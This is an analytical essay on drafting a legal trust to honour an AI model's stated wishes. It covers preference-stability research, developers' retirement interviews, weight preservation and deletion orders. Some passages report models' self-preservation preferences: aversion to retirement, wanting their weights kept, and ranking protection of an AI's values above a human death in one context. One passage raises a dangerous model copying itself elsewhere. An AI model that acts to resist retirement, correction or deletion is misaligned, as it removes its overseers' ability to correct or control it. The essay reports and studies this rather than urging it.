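English civil courts decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so a judge treats a fact as proved if it is more likely than not. American civil courts usually apply much the same standard. A p-value of 5% means that, if the models were unrelated, chance would give a result at least as strong 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the models are 95% likely to be related, because the judge also has to consider how plausible the relationship was before anyone ran the test.

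Suppose a test based on answers catches 80% of real descendants and wrongly flags 5% of other models. If the trustee tests 1,000 models and 100 of them really descend from Orin 3, the test flags 80 descendants and 45 others:

80 ÷ (80 + 45) = 64%

If only 10 of the 1,000 are descendants, it flags 8 of them and about 50 others:

8 ÷ (8 + 50) = 14%

A model flagged by the same test is probably a descendant in the first case but probably not in the second. Other evidence, such as a licence to use Orin 3's weights or an entry in a training log, can make descent probable in the second case too. If the judge put the chance of descent at 50% before the test, a negative result would still leave about a 17% chance that the model was a descendant.

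The p-values from tests on the weights are so small that the starting odds of descent hardly matter. Lawyers would argue instead about whether the expert had the right files, and whether the model was derived from the release or only shares a parent with it.

If the evidence is too weak to prove descent, the trust remains valid, because doubt about a model's ancestry is evidential uncertainty, not uncertainty about the deed's meaning. The trustee leaves out the unproven model and continues with the release. If a lot of money depends on one disputed model, she can ask the court for directions before spending it.

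## Can a purpose be defined by what the model wants?

A developer can define a trust's purpose by what a model has *said* it wants, if the deed fixes which statements count. A purpose defined by what the model really wants, or will want later, is much harder to defend. Orin 3 gives many answers about what it wants, so a trustee who has proved that she is dealing with Orin 3, and not with the safety fine-tune, still can't spend trust money on its wishes until she knows which answer to follow.

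A judge might also doubt whether a model's answers express wishes at all. The drafter can avoid this problem by defining a wish as an answer the model gives under stated conditions, whether or not the answer reveals anything about a mind. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) similarly looked for stable preferences by checking whether models' stated interests matched their choices, and left open whether the models had preferences in any stricter sense.

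### Four readings of "the wishes of Orin 3"

Suppose Orin 3 asked on launch day for the money to be spent on malaria nets. Five years later, the trustee is considering paying $50,000 towards a malaria vaccine trial.

The deed might refer to a fixed written statement of what Orin 3 asked for, which the developer attaches before signing. If the statement reads "buy malaria nets", the trustee can tell without consulting any model that the vaccine trial is outside the purpose. In effect, the developer has made a trust to buy malaria nets, and a court would apply the usual certainty test to the statement's words, whoever wrote them.

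A model may describe what it wants too vaguely for a trust purpose, though. Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3 before retiring it in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model hoped its "spark" would "endure in some form". No trustee could tell which payments would achieve that. The model also wanted to share its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside answering people's questions. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. A trust to publish a weekly essay by Opus 3 would be clear enough, but someone at Anthropic first had to turn a vague interest into a project. The Orin 3 drafter would have to do the same, and then ask Orin 3 whether it accepts the wording.

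The deed should also make the statement binding. In family trusts, a "letter of wishes" is normally guidance that trustees may depart from, and a judge could assume that a statement of wishes is too.

The deed could also refer to wishes that the custodian records on a set date by a set procedure. The custodian would load the sealed copy, ask the questions listed in the deed and file the answers. Until then the trustee can't tell whether the vaccine trial is inside the purpose, but she knows exactly how she will find out. Her doubt is evidential, so this reading is about as certain as an attached statement, provided the procedure leaves nobody a choice about how to run it or how to interpret the answers.

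A deed that refers to Orin 3's wishes "from time to time" requires the trustee to ask again before each payment. With a fixed procedure for asking, she can still classify the vaccine trial, which is within the purpose if Orin 3 asks for it that week. But nobody could say on the day of signing what the trust was for. Asking repeatedly also achieves less than it would with a person, whose wishes change as the person does. The sealed copy never changes, so its answers can differ only because of the questions, the information supplied with them, or chance. (Retraining could also change the answers if the deed lets a retrained model speak for Orin 3.) News that a vaccine now exists is a good reason to ask again, but the developer could provide for asking on one or two later dates instead of leaving the purpose permanently open.

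The most ambitious reading is what Orin 3 would want on reflection, if it knew more and thought for longer. But information can change a model's answer, and "on reflection" doesn't specify how much information is enough. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights, describes a test in which an instance of Claude initially planned to make some use of a feature for ending conversations. When somebody pointed out the difference between the model and one conversation, it objected that it hadn't given informed consent. In conversations with the essay's author, instances of two Claude models also preferred modifying their weights to preserving them exactly. If Orin 3 had asked for its weights to be stored, the trustee might wonder whether it would have asked for improvements instead after more thought. The uncertainty is conceptual, because she could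 know everything about Orin 3 and still have no answer.

A drafter who wants the model to reflect before answering can specify how. The custodian could give Orin 3 a briefing attached to the deed, let it write up to 20,000 words of reasoning, and then ask the questions. The answers would still be a recorded wish, obtained by a longer procedure, and should be as certain as any other.

### Can something that isn't a person choose the purpose?

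An attached statement avoids this objection, because the developer has read Orin 3's words and adopted them as its own. The other readings leave the purpose to be supplied later by something that isn't a legal person. In *Chichester*, Lord Macmillan said that the choice of beneficiaries must be the testator's own, though trustees may select within a class that the testator has defined precisely. A person can hold a power of appointment, which is a legal power to choose where property goes, but a model can't hold any legal power, so the developer would seem to have given the choice to nobody. Even the statutes that let somebody select a purpose later, such as section 409, give that choice to the trustee.

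English law may have no separate rule against delegating the choice. In *Re Beatty* (1990), Mr Justice Hoffmann upheld a will that let trustees give property to whomever they thought fit, and called the supposed rule "a shadow cast by the rule of certainty". The rule also developed around wills, and people who make trusts in their lifetime often let others choose later, sometimes with very wide discretion. The deed in *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1982) let trustees give the fund to anyone in the world apart from a handful of excluded people. The judge upheld that power but rejected the trustees' attempt to pass the fund on with the choice still open.

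The Orin 3 trustee therefore needs a clear instruction in the deed before she follows a model's answers. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), the trustees had signed whatever the settlor put in front of them, and the court set their decisions aside because they had not exercised their own judgment. A trustee with a discretion of her own who simply followed Orin 3's answers would be in much the same position.

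A better reply is that the model's answer is a fact, not an exercise of legal power. A deed might tell a trustee to pay whichever of five hospitals has the longest waiting list on 1 January. The waiting lists determine where the money goes, but the deed doesn't delegate that decision to the hospitals. A custodian who writes down Orin 3's answers is likewise recording a fact. This argument works well only when the possible answers are limited, as they are with five hospitals. If the question is open, the answer could be malaria nets, a firework display or anything else, so the developer hasn't defined a purpose.

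The developer can meet the objection by attaching a schedule of, say, twelve projects, each clear enough to be a valid purpose by itself, and using Orin 3's answers to select among them. The developer has then defined the class, as Lord Macmillan required. Orin 3 can propose projects for the schedule before the signing.

If every project is exclusively charitable, the trust may qualify for the charity exemption. In *Moggridge v Thackwell* (1803), a woman left money to charities that James Vaston was to choose. He died before her, and the court carried out the gift without him. A developer willing to offer only charities could omit much of this drafting.

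Wills raise a further difficulty because a will can adopt an outside document only if the document already exists when the person signs and the will refers to it as existing. Otherwise people could rewrite their wills with unwitnessed notes. In *In the Goods of Smart* (1902), a woman left some belongings to friends whom she might name in a memorandum. She wrote the memorandum later, and the court refused to treat it as part of the will. American courts more readily let a will depend on facts that have some significance apart from it, but an interview that a custodian holds only to direct the money probably has no such significance.

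The rule about wills doesn't apply to a deed signed during the settlor's lifetime, so the Orin 3 deed can refer to a record that the custodian makes later. A founder who wants to create such a trust by will should finish the statement before signing the will. In either case, the document should be easy to identify. In the deed, the developer can identify an existing transcript by its hash and a later one by its custodian, date and file.

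### How stable are a model's answers?

A purpose can be legally certain even if the model's answers are random, just as a deed could tell a trustee to toss a coin between two charities. Stable answers still matter in practice, because if small changes in the question alter the answer, people can dispute any detail the deed leaves open, and a demanding procedure may not identify any wish.

The best-known evidence of structure comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and made them choose. They usually asked each question ten times and put the options in both orders. They then looked for a single set of scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over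 y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x scores 2 and y scores 1 on average, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three options were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the scores stayed much the same across seven languages, misspellings, rewordings and different labels for the options.

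More recently, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found some structure. It tested 106 models with 150,000 queries each, based on social-science surveys, and reported a "crystallized value core" in the advanced ones.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability. They asked five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a second test, models compared job applicants' cover letters. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

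They also repeated a test by Mazeika and colleagues in which GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others. The model again ranked the countries when it had a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when "no preference" was added as a fifth option, it chose that in every comparison. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed something related when they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It picked option A whichever order they were in, but it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They read this as indifference between $3,000 and the car. So the two groups partly agree that a forced choice can produce a preference where the model has little or none. A trust procedure should let the model answer that it has no preference, or the trustee may spend $1 million on a choice the model made only because it had to pick something.

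Context seems to matter more than wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices to five models, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one model's rankings of countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing in 10%, and changing the randomness setting in 5%. The overall order of 50 broader outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied by a factor of about 2.5 for a typical pair. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when it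 had no task.

Models also differ in how much their choices depend on the scenario. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points across eight scenarios, while others' barely changed.

A drafter should ask the model coarse questions in a fixed setting. The model is likely to answer more consistently when asked to choose between malaria nets and computing time than when asked what share of the money each should get.

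### What developers' interviews have found

Anthropic has gone furthest in asking models about their wishes. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to interviewing each model at retirement and recording its preferences, but does not commit it to acting on them. A pilot interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 produced a request to standardise the interviews, and the company then wrote a protocol.

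The most useful numbers come from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Another Claude model conducted about 50 interviews on each of 17 aspects of Mythos Preview's situation, varying its style and persona. An automated judge gave the answers an average consistency score above 8, where 8 meant "highly consistent". In a separate test, the researchers gave the model each choice 30 times, varying the wording and order, and it departed from its majority answer 8% of the time.

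Framing had a much bigger effect. When asked plainly, Mythos Preview chose a measure for its own welfare over minor help for a user 59% of the time. The rate rose to 83–91% when the question came from Anthropic's "model welfare team" or included a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. Either change in framing could decide whether a wish passes an 80% threshold.

Eleos AI Research, an outside group, held 259 interviews with two earlier versions of the same model. The model consistently wanted lasting memory, more self-knowledge and a weaker tendency to hedge. It also reliably mentioned several other wishes, including the preservation of its weights. A trustee could pay for storing the weights, but only the developer could provide most of the rest. The procedure should therefore be to ask Orin 3 what it wants done with the money, rather than what it wants in general.

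Answers also vary between versions. Mythos Preview placed more importance than earlier models on what happens to its weights after retirement, a difference of 55 percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' scores resemble one another more, but Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found little agreement among nine open models about flights, restaurants and products. Each model's preferred answers stabilised quickly under repeated sampling, and the answers depended more on the model than on the wording. Perhaps models agree about poverty and nuclear war but not about smaller matters. Either way, a trustee shouldn't assume that a successor's answer is a good guide to Orin 3's.

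Stated wishes can also differ from behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room matched each model's stated interests, and Claude Sonnet 4 read 55% of its letters there when it could roam freely. When the researchers paid it ten times as many coins to enter a room full of criticism, it read more letters there (4.6 on average, against 2.5 in its preferred room). Claude Opus 4 still slightly favoured its preferred room. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's reports about harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it would do, and *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) also found only a weak link between models' measured values and the actions they favoured.

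The deed has to specify whether a model's "wishes" are its statements or its behaviour, because the word could mean either. A court doesn't have to decide which is better evidence of what the model wants. Statements are the more practical choice, since a trustee can ask a model about malaria nets, for example, but can't easily watch it choose them.

The weakness of a model's statements is that the developer trains the model. Mythos Preview raised this in 83% of its interviews, and according to Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, that model's most frequent concern was also the reliability of its self-reports. A developer could train Orin 3 to ask for something the developer already planned to buy, which would make the purpose certain but the promise worth little.

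### A procedure with 200 answers

Suppose the deed directs the custodian to do the following on one date, 90 days after signing:

1. Load the sealed copy of Orin 3, with no system prompt and at a stated randomness setting.
2. Give it the attached briefing and the schedule of twelve projects, in an order that the deed fixes for each run.
3. Ask which projects, up to three, it wants the trustee to fund. "None" and "no preference" are permitted answers.
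4. Use ten attached wordings of the question, with 20 separate runs for each.
5. Count a project as a wish only if it appears in at least 80% of the runs, which is 16 of 20, under *every* wording.
6. If no project passes, apply the fallback, which is to fund the first four projects in the schedule equally.

The results might look like this:

| Project | Lowest count under any wording | Total out of 200 | A wish? |
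|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 17 of 20 | 190 | Yes |
| Storing the weights | 15 of 20 | 194 | No |
| Computing time | 4 of 20 | 96 | No |

Orin 3 asked for storage more often than for nets, but storage fails because of a single wording, perhaps one that included the cost. This rule is perfectly clear, but it is harsh and gives whoever writes the questions a lot of influence, since one odd wording can defeat every wish. The developer should agree the wordings with the enforcer and with Orin 3 before signing. The fallback shouldn't return money to the developer, because the developer would then gain from a badly worded question.

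The threshold is stricter than it looks. If Orin 3 has the same chance of naming a project in every run, and the runs are independent, the chance of passing all ten wordings is:

| Chance of naming the project in one run | Chance of passing one wording | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 1% |
| 90% | 96% | 64% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 97% |

A wish that Orin 3 expresses in 90% of its answers would fail about a third of the time. Someone who disliked the result could ask for another round, and over three rounds there is a 73% chance that the wish would fail at least once. The deed must therefore provide that the custodian runs the procedure only once and that the recorded result is final, unless the custodian didn't follow the steps.

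Real answers to open questions might not pass. Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings and 100 runs of each. Consciousness, Sonnet 4's most frequent theme overall, came up 25, 80 and 79 times under the three wordings. None of the three models had a topic that would have reached 80% under every wording. Asking a model to choose from a schedule should give steadier answers than letting it name any topic, but the developer would be wise to try the procedure on Orin 3 before signing.

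Fixing the questions in advance has a precedent in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which used five set templates to compare every pair of 16 values and always took the model's most probable next word. Repeated runs of that method are nearly identical, so 20 of them would add almost nothing. The Orin 3 procedure uses some randomness because it is meant to measure how consistently the model gives the same answer. A developer that cares only about certainty could remove the randomness and ask each question once.

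Someone also has to decide which answers express the same wish. "Malaria nets", "global health" and "whatever saves the most lives" overlap but aren't identical. Tagliabue and Dung had another model extract keywords, and noticed that Claude Opus 4 often hinted at a theme without naming it. Requiring Orin 3 to give a project's number avoids most of this problem. The deed should also cover hedging, which was extremely common in the Mythos Preview interviews. It should count an answer like "I'm not sure I have preferences, but project 3" as a vote for project 3.

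### Wishes the trustee can't carry out

Some answers will be clear, but the trustee won't be able to follow them lawfully. For example, Orin 3 might output a request for the trustee to pay somebody to break into a rival's servers. A trustee can't lawfully do that whatever the deed provides, but if the purpose is to carry out all the model's wishes, someone could argue that the trust itself is unlawful. Adding "lawful" before "wishes" removes most of that risk. The word is safe to use because judges decide what is lawful every day, but the deed should specify which country's law applies and that lawfulness is judged at the time the trustee pays.

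Other exclusions are less certain. Redwood Research's foundation would refuse requests that endanger humanity, which is sensible for a board that can use its judgement. But in a purpose trust, the boundary of "any wish that does not endanger humanity" is unclear. Paying for a computing cluster for AI research might fall on either side, and the trustee would have no standard for deciding.

A lawful request can still be too pointless for a court to enforce. In *Brown v Burdett* (1882), a woman directed her trustees to block up most of her house for twenty years, and the judge wouldn't uphold the trust. A court might also refuse to enforce a model's request to print the digits of pi until the money runs out.

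The deed also needs a rule for wishes that conflict. Orin 3 might ask for its weights to be stored unchanged and also for an engineer to improve them. A trustee could do both by keeping two copies, unless the first request was that no altered copy should exist. Two requests might also each need the whole $1 million. The deed could rank passing wishes by their total out of 200, with ties going to the project listed first in the schedule. The trustee would fund the highest in full, then the next if money remains, and skip any that conflicts with one above it. The developer can make "conflicts" clear by marking in the schedule which projects exclude each other. It can do this for twelve projects in an afternoon, and leave out anything unlawful, dangerous or pointless at the same time.

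## What happens if the model is altered, retired or deleted?

A trust for Orin 3 can usually outlast Orin 3 if the trustee already has a record of its requests. For example, a trustee who knows she must buy malaria nets can do so whether the model is on sale, in storage or deleted. The trust is at greater risk if it still needs the model, either because the custodian hasn't questioned it yet or because the trust's purpose is to keep it running.

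### Six events and three purposes

Six things could happen to the model:

- The developer retires Orin 3, which means that it stops offering the model but keeps the weights.
- The developer alters the model in place by putting different weights behind the same name.
- The developer retrains the model so that it asks for less, or for something else.
- The developer chooses to delete every copy.
- A court or regulator orders the developer to delete every copy.
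- The developer loses the weights, perhaps because nobody can find the encryption key.

The table assumes that the deed identifies Orin 3 by its launch-day files, and that nobody outside the developer has a copy.

| Event | Buy the nets Orin 3 asked for | Ask Orin 3 next year | Keep Orin 3 running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired, weights kept | Continues | Sleeps | Sleeps |
| Altered in place | Continues | Sleeps if the old weights survive, otherwise fails | Same |
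| Retrained | Continues | Sleeps if the old weights survive, otherwise fails | Same |
| Deleted by choice | Continues | Fails | Fails |
| Deleted by order | Continues | Fails | Fails |
| Lost | Continues | Sleeps, then fails | Sleeps, then fails |

Informally, a trust "sleeps" when its purpose is impossible for now but may become possible again, so the trustee invests the money and waits. Waiting doesn't make a clear purpose too vague, but the trustee may run out of time. The standard text of section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code allows a non-charitable purpose trust to be enforced for only 21 years, although some states have chosen a different period. Bermuda has removed the time limit for purpose trusts, so a trustee there could wait for a century.

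Much of the table would be different if a custodian held a sealed copy of the model. She could load that copy and ask it questions even after the developer had retired, altered or deleted its own. However, an order to delete the model may also apply to her copy.

Loss is the hardest event to put a date on. Any file that matches the hashes in the deed is Orin 3, so an old backup that turns up in 2040 would bring the model back. English courts can presume a person dead after seven years without news, but have no such rule for files. Unless the deed sets a search period, the trustee won't know when to stop looking.

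### What developers promise about old weights

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that no longer answers requests, and Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. Retirement does not determine whether the weights survive. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

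This is the nearest thing in the industry to what the Orin 3 trust needs, but it covers only storing the weights, not running them. It is a public statement that Anthropic could withdraw, and it doesn't provide for an outside custodian. In a later document about the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. It also commits there to trying to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, and describes deprecation as "potentially a pause".

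Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its website, and to others on request. It has not committed to doing this for every model, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, retired Claude models usually go into "cold storage", and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are the next to be retired, in mid-June 2026.

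OpenAI's retirement policy makes no comparable promise and doesn't commit the company to keeping a model's weights or to deleting them. "Shutdown" in the policy means that a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, the interface that other companies' software uses. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity afterwards, which would interest a trustee whose purpose is to keep a model running. Fine-tunes made on the service shut down with their base model, so under a policy like this the law firm's version of Orin 3 would stop on the same day as Orin 3.

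GPT-4o's retirement has taken most of a year. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the last business customers lost access to it in ChatGPT on 3 April 2026, and users' old conversations now continue with later models. The last two dated versions of the text model in the API are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that users were still campaigning for the model in October. One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights without the training data or methods, and compared this to asking for a cooked dish without its recipe. Publishing a model's weights would make it very hard to lose, but also very hard to delete.

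The main objection to keeping weights is that a model may prove too dangerous to keep. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines that a model already in use turns out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping its weights could then be reckless, because somebody might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. Haggstrom thinks this is plausible enough that Anthropic shouldn't have committed to preserving weights, and adds that nobody should deploy a model that people must appease. A reader of the post suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure facility for a limited time, so that researchers could study it before it is permanently deleted.

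In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applauded the commitment as more than he had seen from other labs, though he also wanted practical ways to preserve access. Such voluntary promises do not have a great record. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. This doesn't make Anthropic likely to delete old models, since storage is cheap. But a developer that wants Orin 3 to rely on its promise would do better to put the obligation in a contract with the custodian, who could sue to enforce it.

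### Orders to delete

US regulators have made companies delete models built with unlawfully used data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms developed from those pictures, including any trained only partly on them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term about face images and also had to direct outside companies to delete their copies.

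These cases concerned specialised systems, and an agency might hesitate to order the destruction of a general model that millions of people use. But in its 2023 copyright complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its articles. Under its $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic had to destroy pirated book files but could keep its models.

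A broad deletion order would seriously threaten Orin 3. If 1% of its 10 trillion training tokens came from an unlawful source, the developer could not easily remove their influence from the finished weights, so it might have to delete the whole model. An order like the one against Rite Aid could also reach the custodian's sealed copy, and the trustee can't lawfully spend trust money on hiding that copy. She can still buy malaria nets, because the transcript in which Orin 3 asked for them is not a model.

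All three FTC cases ended in settlements, which makes it harder to distinguish deletion by order from deletion by choice. A developer that would gain from Orin 3's deletion could offer to delete it in return for a smaller fine, then tell the trustee that the government required it. If a deed treats ordered deletions more leniently than voluntary ones, that leniency should not cover orders the developer agreed to.

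An order may also require only that a model be taken offline. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) also describes Washington pulling Fable 5. Users were complaining about Fable 5's answers in July, so the interruption was short. A trust to keep that model running would have been dormant for a few weeks, but it would have terminated if it had been badly worded to end "when the model ceases to be available".

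### Retraining a model to want less

The developer can also change Orin 3's requests without deleting anything. Suppose the deed defines Orin 3 as whatever the developer currently sells under that name. A little training could make the model stop requesting malaria nets and request only storage of its weights, which would cost about $10,000 over thirty years. Under section 409, a court can decide that a trust holds more money than its purpose needs, and the excess then goes to the settlor unless the deed provides otherwise. The developer could ask for $990,000 back without breaching the deed.

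Developers have respectable reasons for this kind of training. Anthropic says in its 2025 commitment that reducing models' resistance to shutdown partly involves training them to view it more positively. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their own retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer, but they might simply have been trained better. A trustee cannot tell from a newer model's calm answers which explanation is right.

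*Model weight preservation* notes that a developer could train models to prefer having their weights preserved and then satisfy that preference by preserving them. The same method works for nearly any preference, so the essay questions whether this use is especially worthwhile. With a trust, the method would do harm because the promise came before the training. Orin 3 helped find the flaws in return for one thing, and the developer would be training it to accept something else that costs the developer less.

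A deed that takes Orin 3's wishes from the launch-day weights protects them from later training, which produces new files and leaves the old ones unchanged. But it also prevents honest corrections. If engineers later discovered that a training bug had made Orin 3 ask for malaria nets, the trustee would still have to buy the nets. That drawback seems acceptable when the party making the corrections also gets the leftover money.

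### Failure at the start and failure later

Suppose the trustee has spent $400,000 on nets when somebody challenges the trust. The consequences depend on whether it was ever valid.

If the purpose was always too vague, the trustee held the whole $1 million on a resulting trust for the developer from the first day and had no authority to buy nets with it. In principle she owes the developer the $400,000 she spent as well as the $600,000 she still has, though a judge would probably be reluctant to let the developer complain about payments it had asked her to make. If the purpose was valid but became impossible in the fourth year, the purchases remain valid and only the $600,000 goes back to the developer.

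*Re Abbott Fund Trusts* (1900) is an example of later failure. Subscribers had given money to support two deaf women, and after both women died the judge returned what was left to the subscribers. In *Re Andrew's Trust* (1905), friends of a dead clergyman had paid for his children's education, and the judge let the children keep what was left because he treated education as merely the motive for a gift to them. A court could not do the same for Orin 3, because the model can't own the remaining money.

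A default gift prevents a resulting trust by naming somebody else to take the property if the main purpose fails or ends. It should expressly cover both a purpose that is void from the start and one that ends later. "If Orin 3 is deleted, to the Red Cross" would not help if a judge held that the words about successors were void from the start, because Orin 3 would not have been deleted. The gift must also be clear enough to work by itself, because if it fails too, the property goes back to the developer.

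### When deletion pays

A deed might require the custodian to question Orin 3 in five years and have no default gift. If the developer holds the only copy of the model's weights and deletes them this year, it saves $10,000 in storage and gets $1 million back.

The enforcer would probably sue. Suppose that she has a 40% chance of keeping the money away from the developer, and that the developer's lawyers cost $150,000:

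(60% × $1,000,000) + $10,000 − $150,000 = $460,000

So deletion still pays, unless the developer expects it to do more than $460,000 of damage to its reputation and research. A company might well expect that much damage today, while people are watching its promises, but it might not in ten years, when Orin 3 is long forgotten.

With a default gift to an unconnected charity, the developer gains only the $10,000 from deleting the model. The charity has to be truly unconnected, because a developer that had already planned to give it $200,000 could cancel that donation once the trust money arrived, and would then gain $210,000 from the deletion.

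The temptation shrinks as the trustee spends the money. If she spends $100,000 a year, only $300,000 is left to recover after seven years. Redwood Research's delayed-payment scheme leaves nearly the full amount at stake for the whole period.

The law doesn't clearly prevent a developer from altering, retiring or deleting its model. In *Alghussein Establishment v Eton College* (1988), the House of Lords presumed that a contract does not let a party profit from its own breach. But a developer that deletes its own file breaches no contract unless it has promised to keep the file, so it would have to make that promise, preferably to the custodian or the trustee.

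Other people can have the same motive. Lawyers who draft pet trusts often advise against leaving the remaining money to the carer, who would then gain financially if the pet died. Similarly, if the default gift went to the custodian, she would gain by losing the sealed copy.

### Animals, charities and shares

No court has decided what happens to a trust when the AI model it names disappears, so a judge would look to similar trusts, most obviously those for animals. Under section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trust for the care of one or more animals ends when the last of them dies. Any remaining property goes where the deed directs, or otherwise to the settlor or the settlor's successors.

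This rule would suit a trust to keep Orin 3 running, which is a kind of care. It doesn't suit a trust to buy malaria nets, because people will still need nets after Orin 3 is gone, whereas a dead dog needs no food. A retired model, unlike a dead dog, can also run again as long as a copy exists. *Model weight preservation* questions how much that helps the model. It argues that a man whose stored DNA was later used to create people with his genes would not have survived as one of them. The essay concedes that weights, unlike DNA, encode a psychology, but argues that a distant double with the same psychology wouldn't amount to survival either. A court need not settle this if the deed names the weights, because it would only have to establish whether they still exist.

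Section 408 also shows the risk of overfunding a trust, because it lets a court take away money that the animal doesn't need. In 2008 a New York judge applied that state's similar law to the hotel owner Leona Helmsley's $12 million trust for her dog Trouble and cut it to $2 million. A $1 million trust that only stores a model's weights would be far more overfunded than Trouble's.

Charities often merge, close or change their names, so courts have often had to decide whether a gift to one still takes effect. In *Re Faraker* (1912), a woman left £200 to "Mrs Bailey's Charity, Rotherhithe". Hannah Bayly had founded a charity there for poor widows in 1756, but officials had since merged it with others into a fund for the local poor, with no special provision for widows. The Court of Appeal gave the money to the merged fund because it considered that the old charity still existed in altered form.

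Heron 2's owner might cite *Faraker* to claim that Orin 3 continues to exist in the merged model, but that argument would be weak. Courts tend to save charitable gifts, and the court in *Faraker* saved one even though the widows lost out. A trust for one model's wishes gives no reason to accept a merged model with different wishes.

*Re Harwood* (1936) is more troubling for a careful drafter because it suggests that precise identification can make a gift more likely to fail. A woman left money to peace societies in Wisbech and Belfast. The Wisbech society had closed before she died, and that gift failed. Nobody could show that the Belfast society had ever existed, but the judge saved that gift because he reasoned that she must have wanted to help the cause of peace rather than one particular body. The more exactly a settlor identifies something real, the more it looks as if she wanted only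 that thing. A list of hashes is about as exact as a description can be, so a default gift is more important in a deed that uses one.

In *Re Slevin* (1891), an orphanage was open when its benefactor died but closed before his executors had paid the legacy. The Court of Appeal held that the money already belonged to the orphanage, so it was kept for charity instead of returning to his estate. If Orin 3 could own property, its developer would permanently give up the money when the developer signed the deed. Because Orin 3 can't own property, any money left when the model is deleted returns to the developer unless the deed prevents that.

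When a specific thing left in a will has changed, courts ask whether it has changed in substance or only in form. In *Re Clifford* (1912), a man left 23 shares in a bank. Before he died, the bank changed its name and split each share into four, and the judge gave the legatee 92 new shares. In *Re Slater* (1907), the will referred to the testator's stock in the Lambeth Waterworks Company, but a public water board had taken over the company and given him its own stock instead. The Court of Appeal held that the gift had failed because the new stock was not the old stock "changed in name and form only".

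Strictly, these cases concern changes between the signing of a will and a death, while a lifetime deed takes effect at once. But the same question is useful for a model. Splitting two weights files into eight is like *Clifford*. Replacing Orin 3 with Orin 4 is like *Slater*, even if the developer offers Orin 4 as full compensation. The safety fine-tune is harder to classify. Most of its weights have barely changed, but it now answers that it has no wishes, which seems to be a change of substance in a trust about the model's wishes.

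### Asking a court to change the purpose

If a trust was valid when it was created but later develops problems, a court may be able to give it a new purpose. In Bermuda the court may approve one "if it thinks fit". The Act lists no grounds, so the trustee need not show that the old purpose has become impossible.

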